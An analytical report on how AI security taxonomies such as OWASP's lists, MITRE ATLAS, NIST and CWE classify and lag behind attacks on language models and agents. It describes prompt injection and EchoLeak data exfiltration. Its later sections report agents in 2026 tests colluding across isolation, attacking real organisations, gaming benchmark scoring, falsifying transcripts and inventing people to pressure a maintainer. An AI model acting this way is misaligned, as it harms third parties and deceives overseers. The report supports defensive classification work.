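Only the 2025 revision added or removed categories. One of its two additions, system prompt leakage, covers users who get an application to reveal the hidden instructions its developer wrote. This attack was already well known, since a student had got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions in February 2023, six months before the first edition. The other addition followed the spread of retrieval-augmented generation, which many developers were using by 2024. In this method, software searches a store of documents and gives the model relevant passages. The store has its own weaknesses. For example, when several customers share a system,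 an attacker may be able to infer what another customer's documents contain even though the login controls work, according to SC Media.

A revision can also turn a listed attack into an unlisted one. The 2023 category for model theft covered both an intruder who copies a model's weights and a customer who asks a model enough questions to train an imitation of it. OWASP moved the second into unbounded consumption, and the first no longer has an obvious place on the list. OWASP also dropped insecure plugin design a few months after OpenAI retired ChatGPT's plugins in April 2024. Developers now use tools for the same purpose, and OWASP covers much of that risk under excessive agency.

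In 2026 OWASP kept all ten categories but renamed one, moved eight and widened several, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the web security company Invicti. Prompt injection now explicitly covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that stay in an agent's memory after a session ends. Data and model poisoning now includes tampering during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Improper output handling now includes programs that automatically fetch a web address in a model's answer, which can send private data to an attacker. Hidden context exposure extends beyond the developer's instructions to anything else the model sees but the user isn't meant to, such as descriptions of the tools an agent can call.

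In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Mend.io approves of widening old categories rather than creating new ones. Teams keep the names they know, and an analyst who finds an instruction hidden in an audio file can record it under an existing category. Some of the widening is smaller than it looks, since the 2025 entry for prompt injection already included an example of an instruction hidden in an image. Wider categories also make counts harder to compare across years. If a company records more prompt injections in 2027 than in 2025, part of the rise may come from the new definition.

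### The three meanings of LLM03

OWASP numbers its categories by rank, so when a category moves, it gets a new code and its old code goes to another category. LLM03 meant training data poisoning in 2023, supply chain in 2025 and excessive agency in 2026. Only LLM01 has had the same meaning in all three editions, and every code from LLM03 to LLM10 changed meaning in August 2026. OWASP's full codes include the year, as in LLM03:2026, which removes the ambiguity, but people often leave it out.

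In the public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the developer emmanuelgjr labels incidents with codes from the 2025 list but omits the year (for example, LLM06). According to the documentation, maintainers should update the file that defines the codes when a new version of a framework is released. If somebody did that but forgot to recode the incidents, every case of excessive agency would be mislabeled as unbounded consumption. The CVE numbers in the same records would still be correct, because nobody gives an old CVE number to a new flaw.

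Old numbering also stays in use. In July 2026, CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* still explained the 2023 edition. OWASP's own site was briefly inconsistent too. When Eric (2026) checked it for *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* on both 5 and 12 August, the project's main page presented the 2025 list as the latest, although another page already had the 2026 edition. Two people who consulted the site that week could have used LLM03 for different risks.

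### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 ranking

The earlier rankings relied only on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that classifiers built by the project read the records and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders kept the data's share low so that one year of noisy data could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

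The votes closely matched the incident data on excessive agency. In a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls this the clearest match of any risk. The votes and data differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which was near the top by incident count. Misinformation rose two places. Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but OWASP counted incidents and did not add up their costs.

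Prompt injection won the vote, but the incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten. A simple weighted average of ranks would probably not have kept it first. Ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, it would have scored no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that votes and data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which would have scored 2 and taken first place if it ranked second in both. OWASP may therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes. A large enough lead in the vote could then outweigh the incident data.

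The result also implies that the classifiers had at least eleven categories to choose from, because prompt injection could fall outside the top ten only if at least ten other categories had more incidents. OWASP must therefore have considered at least one category that did not make the list. But neither Wilson's account nor Invicti's mentions a "none of these" option for incidents that were clear enough to classify but matched no category. Without that option, the classifiers would have forced those incidents into existing categories. The data could then have changed the order of the known risks but could not have revealed a missing one.

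The remaining 1,075 records, 14% of the total, lacked the detail needed to sort them. They resemble the vulnerabilities that the NVD marks "noinfo". Most may be careless reports, but some may be vague because the person reporting had no name for what had happened. Reading a random hundred would give a rough idea of how many are vague for that reason.

OWASP has collected data through a closed list before. According to Contrast Security, OWASP requested data on 35 specific CWE weaknesses for the 2017 edition of its older list, the Top Ten for web applications. It dropped that restriction for the 2021 edition and received data on almost 400. Even with an open request, companies can report only what they look for. Miessler, in *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science*, argues from experience as an OWASP project leader that vendors' figures are heavily skewed towards the vulnerabilities that their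 business and training emphasise.

### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

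That could be true, but the incident counts can't confirm it. A high count would have suggested a serious risk, and OWASP takes a low count as evidence of a serious risk that teams are successfully defending against. The explanation also seems to conflict with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving prompt injection faster than models are learning to detect it. Both claims can be true if companies limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds, as OWASP advises, because the attack may then cause no harm that anyone reports.

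The low count could also result from how people file incidents. Prompt injection is a method, while several other categories describe results. If hidden text makes an agent email customer files to a stranger, an analyst could reasonably choose prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. As with the xterm flaw, the category depends on the analyst's point of view. It also depends on what was reported, since a report that mentions only the leaked files gives a classifier no reason to choose prompt injection.

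The choice of databases probably matters as well. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws in particular products, which vendors can patch. Prompt injection has no complete patch, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained to ReversingLabs. An attack on an agent that a company built for its own use may also never get a CVE number. Databases of AI harms have a different bias. MIT's *Incident View*, which uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that reporting is voluntary and that the model may misclassify some reports. People can easily recognise and report a chatbot's false answer, but they may never notice a hidden instruction.

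Prompt injection could have a much higher count in a different collection. The dataset by emmanuelgjr has 7,725 "incidents", but it includes an entry for each type of test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses. Many of those tests are jailbreaks or prompt injections, so they add to the count even though they aren't attacks on anyone.

OWASP could test its explanation by rereading a sample of the incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency and recording each one's cause separately from its result. If prompt injection is a common cause, the way incidents were filed would explain much of its low count. OWASP could also compare organisations with strong and weak defences. If defences are keeping the count low, the organisations with weaker ones should have more incidents. Until someone makes these checks, the low count is poor evidence either that the risk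 is small or that the defences work, so giving the incident data only a quarter of the weight looks reasonable.

### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its ten risks are:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
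- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

OWASP created the second list because developers had started using models differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when the LLM list began, most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with lasting memory, access to files and permission to act were normal. The 2026 edition of the LLM list is therefore the first to define a boundary between the two lists. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems.

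A second list also let OWASP add agentic risks without removing or merging entries in the LLM top ten. Some of the agentic entries are versions of older ones. For instance, attackers usually hijack an agent's goal through prompt injection, and both lists have a supply chain entry. But insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, had no real equivalent on the LLM list.

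The boundary between the LLM list and the agentic list is hard to apply. The travel company's search bill fits unbounded consumption on the LLM list, but the agent ran it up by calling a paid tool, which could make it tool misuse on the agentic list. Invicti notes that the LLM entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption now refer readers to the agentic list, and that many companies need both lists. Mend.io suggests setting the lists aside at first and asking whether each system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. A company can answer those questions before it knows of any attack, and the answers stay valid when OWASP revises a list.

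### The growth of ATLAS

ATLAS has no fixed number of places, so MITRE can add an entry without removing another. The catalogue began in October 2020, and MITRE's data file for release 2026.07 gives a creation date for each of its 16 tactics:

| Created | Tactics |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging |
| January 2022 | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Defense Evasion, Discovery, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |
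| October 2023 | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access |
| April 2024 | Command and Control |
| October 2025 | Lateral Movement |

Only the first two tactics are specific to AI. The file links the other fourteen to tactics in ATT&CK, including all four that MITRE has added since 2022. Attackers had been stealing passwords and moving between machines for decades, but these goals became relevant to ATLAS as AI systems acquired accounts, permissions and connections to other software. The entry for Lateral Movement, for example, describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user. New ways of attacking AI appear in ATLAS mostly as techniques, such as Agentic Resource Consumption in March 2026.

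A catalogue that borrows tactics from another can become outdated when the original changes. MITRE had already split the Defense Evasion tactic in ATT&CK when it last modified the ATLAS file on 27 May, but ATLAS still lists Defense Evasion as a single tactic.

MITRE also keeps an entry's identifier when it changes the name. The ATLAS technique AML.T0053 used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise and is now AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a team that recorded the identifier in 2023 can still find the right entry. OWASP removed its plugin category, LLM07, at the next revision and has since reused the code for system prompt leakage and then for misinformation.

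Each ATLAS technique also has a "maturity" rating for the strength of the evidence behind it. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if testers have used it successfully against a realistic system, and "Realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. Acquiring public AI models and data is Realized. Searching academic journals for details of a victim's AI is only Feasible, although anyone can read a journal, because the rating depends on documented use, not difficulty. The rating lets MITRE list an attack before it has had a victim without implying that the attack is common. A vote on the ten most important risks is more likely to omit such an attack.

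### The two editions of the NIST taxonomy

NIST published the first edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in January 2024 (the title says 2023) and the second in March 2025. Both separate predictive AI from generative AI and sort attacks largely by what the attacker wants. Three goals apply to both kinds: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. The first edition had a fourth goal for generative AI, "abuse", which covered repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends. The second edition replaced it with "misuse enablement", which covers getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use.

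NIST also reorganised the chapter on generative AI, added an index of attacks and defences, and wrote a section on agents. That section treats attacks on agents mainly as prompt injection with worse consequences, since a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. Nine months later, OWASP created ten categories specifically for agents. NIST's approach needs fewer revisions because a new kind of agent doesn't require a new class of attack, but OWASP's gives security teams more specific things to check.

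### New attacks and new arrangements

New technology prompted most of the additions that weren't just renamed entries. OWASP added vector and embedding weaknesses after developers adopted document search. It added entries on cascading failures and communication between agents after developers began connecting agents to one another. New technology also prompted MITRE's techniques for agents. System prompt leakage and the four ATLAS tactics added since 2022 were known attacks or goals that the maintainers had not listed separately.

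The 2026 edition of the OWASP list kept the same ten categories and mostly rearranged known risks. The new order may be useful, because a team that works down the list will now reach excessive agency sooner. But an attack that fitted no category in July 2026 would still have fitted none in August, unless one of the wider definitions covered it.

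## Which AI attacks appeared before any list had a category for them?

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, eleven months before the first OWASP LLM Top 10. Security teams had no list of LLM risks to consult, and because of the name, it was easy to treat the attack as related to SQL injection, which they had known since the 1990s. The lists existed by 2025, but new cases were still hard to classify: a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, the abuse of an agent called OpenClaw, and break-ins by AI agents that their developers were only testing.

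### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, someone supplies data that a system follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. David C, who wrote the post and is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, has noticed that many people with web security experience assume the two attacks work alike. He considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests the wrong remedy.

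Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, and websites rarely have the flaw now. For example, a website that looks up customers by name sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever the visitor typed.

A language model has no equivalent gap for the CV, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritize instructions, mark the outside text as data, or screen that text for attacks. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they all add a distinction the model doesn't enforce. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them.

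Someone who classifies prompt injection with SQL injection will look for a fix equivalent to the parameterised query. If a vendor claims to sell one, a developer may trust it and give the model access to payments or customer records. David C instead advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary software rules to limit what the model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool.

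ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reports that the centre had earlier made the comparison itself. David C keeps part of that warning. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. The comparison may therefore be useful for predicting the damage, even though the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection.

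OWASP gave prompt injection its own category in its first LLM list, and CWE later added a separate entry, CWE-1427. The CWE entry's title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", still shows the influence of the older attack because it implies that a developer could neutralise the input properly.

### The confused deputy of 1988

David C would rather classify prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, which is also an old idea. A confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into using permissions the user doesn't have. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. A user asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

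The remedy is to tie each permission to the request it serves. If the compiler had used its own permission to save its statistics and the user's permission to save the user's output, the second request would have failed.

A sceptic can argue that most attacks on AI agents are the same problem in a new setting. An email assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's message and forwards its owner's files is also a "confused deputy", a program that uses its permissions for the wrong person. CWE has an entry for this weakness too, CWE-441, which is older than today's language models.

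David C agrees about the resemblance but calls LLMs "inherently confusable". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with an LLM. He recommends a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is a coarser version of the remedy for the compiler, which could use a different permission for each file. A model that has read its owner's request and a stranger's email together can't reliably track which of them it is acting for, so the developer has to lower its permissions for the whole task. This makes the assistant much safer, but it may be unable to do what its owner wanted.

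### When a category is new

The two comparisons suggest that an attack needs a new category if filing it under an old one leads to a defence that fails even when people carry it out properly. A failure caused by a forgotten patch isn't evidence that the list is missing a category.

Whether prompt injection counts as new depends on which older category it is compared with. It is new compared with SQL injection, because nobody can build the equivalent of a parameterised query for today's models. It is much less new if treated as a confused deputy problem, because limiting permissions works, though it makes the system somewhat less useful. The sceptics are right that a suitable old class existed in 2022, but many people used a different one.

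### EchoLeak and the "LLM Scope Violation"

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make it disclose confidential data by sending an employee an email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open a link or do anything else the attacker wanted. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim Labs published the flaw, called EchoLeak, on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A CISA assessment three days later recorded no exploitation.

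Aim Labs also coined the term "LLM Scope Violation" for this type of flaw. United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* presents it as a new class in which untrusted outside input gets an AI system to retrieve privileged data and send it out.

The lists of the time already had categories for the parts of the attack, but no entry for the whole chain. OWASP's 2025 list for LLMs included prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper analysing the case, matches each step to that list, OWASP's list for web applications and a NIST catalogue of security controls. Willison (2025) didn't think the chain needed its own entry. He called EchoLeak an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His own term for the conditions behind those attacks was the "lethal trifecta": access to private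 data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

Microsoft filed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. The record, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes it as "Ai command injection" and assigns it to CWE-74, the broad family that includes SQL injection. CWE-74 fits poorly because its title refers to neutralising "special elements", such as the quotation marks that can end a value in a database command, while an email can carry an instruction to a model in ordinary prose. Microsoft chose this older, broader entry even though a closer one, CWE-1427 for prompt injection, had existed for months. In November 2026 the record still had no other CWE entry.

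Microsoft and NIST also disagreed about EchoLeak's severity, scoring it 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10 respectively. The score depends partly on whether an attack's effects go beyond the "scope" of the flawed component, meaning the part of the system whose permissions that component's security rules control. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak's effects did, while NIST judged that they didn't. They also disagreed about whether an attacker could alter data. Aim Labs used "scope" more loosely, but Microsoft and NIST had in effect disagreed about something close to the property that supposedly defined the new class.

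Whether EchoLeak passes the test for a new category depends on how people think prompt injection should be defended against. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, and EchoLeak got past it. If "prompt injection" simply means "install a filter", the old category led to a defence that failed. But removing one of Willison's three conditions would have worked against EchoLeak, so the old category was adequate for people who already expected filters to fail. "Scope violation" is still a more useful label than "command injection", because it directs attention to what Copilot could retrieve while reading a stranger's message.

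The term "LLM Scope Violation" is still used, but it has not become a category in the OWASP list. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents' memory, uses it for what went wrong in EchoLeak and calls the attacker's method "indirect injection". In September and October 2025, MITRE added ATLAS techniques for extracting documents through an AI assistant and for planting prompts in applications that accept outside text, including email. Both would help an analyst classify EchoLeak, although neither entry mentions it.

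### OpenClaw and MITRE's seven new techniques

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's computer and accounts with little supervision. Users extend it with "skills", which are add-ons that other people publish. On 9 February 2026, in its *OpenClaw Investigation*, MITRE (2026) described four cases:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet, with access to passwords for connected services.
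- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill, which showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could put the agent under an attacker's lasting remote control.

MITRE calls these incidents, but researchers found or demonstrated all four. Each became a case study in ATLAS. In MITRE's account, only the one-click flaw has a CVE number, which makes sense because it affected particular versions of the software. An open control panel is closer to a configuration mistake, and a poisoned skill is a problem with what users install.

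MITRE reports that it "discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", without marking which they are. Its table lists fourteen:

- Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application
- Drive-by Compromise
- AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software
- AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model
- User Execution: Malicious Link
- LLM Prompt Injection
- AI Agent Context Poisoning
- Escape to Host
- Modify AI Agent Configuration
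- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting
- Credentials from AI Agent Configuration
- Data from AI Services
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation

At least nine of these were already in ATLAS by November 2025. The creation dates in MITRE's data file give a better idea of what was new. Six techniques date from 30 January 2026, in the middle of the OpenClaw reports:

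| ATLAS technique | Linked ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | None |
| Malicious Link | T1204 |
| Escape to Host | T1611 |
| Exploitation for Credential Access | T1211 |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion | T1211 |
| AI Agent (as a channel for remote control) | None |

The seventh may be AML.T0104, a number missing from the current file. The match is an imperfect inference from the dates, since two of the four cases are dated a few days after the techniques.

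If these are the right techniques, most of them were new only to ATLAS, since four of the six link to techniques in ATT&CK. (The two exploitation techniques share one ATT&CK number, probably through a copying error.) MITRE's claim that the seven are unique to OpenClaw seems inconsistent with its next sentence, which says that people had demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere.

Malicious Link looks like an old category by the test above. The one-click case was handled like any software flaw, with a report, a CVE number and a list of affected versions, and nothing in MITRE's account suggests that this was wrong. Escape to Host is less clear. The term normally refers to breaking out of a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, and the obvious response is to harden the container. But the ATLAS entry also includes attackers who change an agent's settings so that it runs its tools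 outside the container, and hardening doesn't help there because the agent has permission to work outside it.

The two techniques without a link to ATT&CK are the most likely to be new. A company looking for a remote-control channel usually searches for an unfamiliar program or a connection that shouldn't exist. That search can miss OpenClaw, because the user installed it and it normally runs commands and contacts websites. Similarly, someone who scans a skill for malicious code may find none, because the harmful part can be a written instruction for the agent to compromise its own system.

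MITRE later drew a boundary much like the one this test would produce. It added a broader technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in March 2026 and split it in July by whether the attacker tampers with a tool's description, code or replies. A defender has to inspect something different in each case. MITRE also notes in the entry that a tool package that merely delivers ordinary malware may be better described as a malicious package, so an analyst can use the older category where the older defence works.

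OpenClaw also changed how quickly MITRE could respond, or at least coincided with that change. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a first "Rapid Response Report", meant to give defenders guidance soon after a major AI event.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

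Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

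Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

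The third set of cases came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. On 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped the related tests. The agent had also invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

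People classified these events differently. Deepwatch, a security company, tagged the Hugging Face intrusion "Agentic Threat Actor", which treats the agents as the attackers. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". AISI called its own case "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but it later reclassified them as misalignment, meaning the models themselves had behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

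### Mistake or misalignment?

Anthropic's change of category is the clearest use of the test in these cases, because the company tried the defence that the first category implied. If a model attacks a real target because it honestly believes the target is simulated, clearer evidence that the target is real should stop it. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from various points, with edits that made the environment look more real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

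The same approach worked better on Opus 4.7. The model had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. "Honest mistake" was therefore a tolerable category for this incident, though a poor one for the other, which began with the same kind of misconfiguration.

McKerchar's category, a failure of containment, also suggests a defence, better isolation, that works in some of the cases. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI's test needed that connection, so isolation wasn't an option, although tighter limits on what the agent could do online might have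 helped.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It had reported milder examples of both in earlier models and says the incidents were not "categorically new failure modes". Although Anthropic already had a name for the behaviour, it did not anticipate this form of it in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

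### An attack without a human adversary

ATLAS can describe most of what the agents did. For example, an analyst could file the package that Mythos 5 published under Malicious Package. But ATLAS's tactics are all defined in terms of an adversary. Deploy AI Agent, an entry from January 2026, comes closest to covering an agent that makes its own decisions. According to that entry, launching one "represents a loss of control for the adversary", but an adversary still launches it. In the break-ins, the people who launched the agents were running a test and wanted nothing from the victims.

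An analyst could treat the agent as the adversary, as Deepwatch did. This works well for the victim, since Hugging Face had to remove an intruder and secure its systems, much as it would have with a human intruder. But as with the xterm flaw, the best category depends on who is analysing the attack. OpenAI had to find out why agents it was running had started cooperating on an attack. A catalogue of attackers' goals is little help with that, because ATLAS lists goals such as theft and disruption, while the agents were mostly trying to find out how someone would mark their work.

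Security teams could reasonably class the agents as insider threats, an older category for trusted parties who misuse their access. Some defences against insiders still apply, such as AISI's alert for traffic leaving through Tor, which didn't depend on whether a person or a model had sent it. Others apply less easily. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution deters employees but does little to deter an agent in a test, and few plans for insider threats assume that hundreds of insiders will start working together within days.

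The "rogue agents" entry in OWASP's agentic list, published seven months before the Hugging Face attack, seems to fit the attack better than any ATLAS tactic. A laboratory using only ATLAS would have to fill in the missing adversary on its own. The entries MITRE added at the end of July 2026, on poisoned tools, models and datasets, still begin with "Adversaries may".

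## How fast does an attack list go stale?

OWASP listed rogue agents before the Hugging Face attack, but prompt injection had a name well before any OWASP list included it. Since a list can be early for one attack and late for another, its publication date is a poor guide to how stale it is. Four measures are more informative:

- the lag between an attack's first public description and its entry in the list
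- the share of new attacks that need a new category
- the share of cases in residual categories, such as "other", or in overfull ones, which hold so many different attacks that the label tells an analyst little
- the change between versions, meaning the share of entries that the maintainers add, remove or redefine

Measuring the lag or the share of attacks that need a new category requires knowing about attacks that are missing from the list. A team can calculate the share of cases in residual or overfull categories from its own records, and anyone with two versions of a list can compare them.

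### The lag for prompt injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, followed instructions contained in a text instead of translating it. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection".

| Date | Event | Days since naming |
|---|---|---:|
| 12 September 2022 | Willison names the attack | 0 |
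| 27 March 2023 | A contributor sends CWE a first submission on it | 196 |
| 1 August 2023 | OWASP publishes version 1.0 of its LLM list | 323 |
| 22 August 2023 | A second contributor sends CWE a submission | 344 |
| 21 June 2024 | CWE receives the submission that became CWE-1427 | 648 |
| 19 November 2024 | MITRE publishes CWE-1427 | 799 |

The OWASP date comes from the slides OWASP (2023) used to present version 1.0. The submission dates come from the history of CWE's entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, and MITRE (2024) announced the release that contained that entry.

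OWASP's lag was just under eleven months, and CWE's was about two years and two months. Much of OWASP's lag passed before anyone had started a list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Steve Wilson wrote the first draft alone over a weekend in spring 2023, and OWASP approved the project that May.

CWE already existed, so its lag is more informative, but the length of that lag depends on where the count starts. MITRE added the entry 603 days after the first submission, but only 151 days after the submission that became the entry, which came from Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian. MITRE also used parts of the two earlier submissions in the final text. The entry's history includes no reason for the 452 days between the first submission and Rattray's.

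The attack was also known before it got its current name. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The report was private, so the maintainers of a public list could not have acted on it. Still, it shows that measuring the lag from the first public description can understate how long an attack has been possible.

Whether CWE's lag has ended is also debatable. In *CWE-1427*, MITRE warns analysts that jailbreaks and prompts built from untrusted third-party sources, as in indirect prompt injection, might need a different entry. EchoLeak was an indirect injection, which makes Microsoft's choice of the broader CWE-74 a little easier to understand.

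Even when a list has the right entry, the advice in it can be out of date. In his original post, Willison suggested that the solution might resemble the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time. Yet in January 2026 CWE-1427 still rated cleaning up user input as highly effective. In one of its examples, a chatbot reveals a secret, and the suggested fix is to add an instruction not to reveal it. The entry also recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether, and MITRE revised the examples in October 2026.

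After a new entry is published, analysts also have to start using it. By mid-November 2026, two years after CWE-1427 was published, the CWE record listed only 29 vulnerabilities under it.

The average time attacks waited for an entry makes a list look more current than it is, because it leaves out attacks that are still waiting. Someone comparing lists should also count those attacks, using the time they have waited so far.

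The release schedule also adds a delay. Even if maintainers accept every attack immediately, an attack published at a random moment waits on average half the interval between releases. OWASP left 21 months between its 2025 and 2026 editions, so the average wait was more than ten months. MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so the average wait there is about two weeks.

### CWE's AI categories

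Another problem for CWE, which faster releases would not solve, is that it lists weaknesses in products, while most names for attacks on AI describe what an attacker does. MITRE's notes for the AI category it added in April 2026 acknowledge that people still struggle to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, much recent research has focused on attacks, and efforts to describe the weaknesses are at an early stage. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities also turn out to be about ordinary software flaws.

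The category contains only four weaknesses: failing to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failing to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and unsafe settings for running a model. A companion category contains general weaknesses that often appear in AI products, such as letting an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. The two categories together cover 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*.

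MITRE also lists three of the four AI-specific weaknesses, including prompt injection, in the companion category for weaknesses that are common in software without AI. This may be a mistake, but it fits MITRE's admission that the boundaries are unclear.

OWASP gave excessive agency a category, whereas MITRE's CWE treats the term as another name for CWE-250, an existing weakness in which a program runs with more privileges than it needs. The older category seems adequate because its remedy, removing the unnecessary privileges, also works for an agent.

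### New attacks in 932 papers

The largest attempt to count new LLM attacks comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected 932 papers published between 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every named attack on models in use, excluding attacks on training. They found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers.

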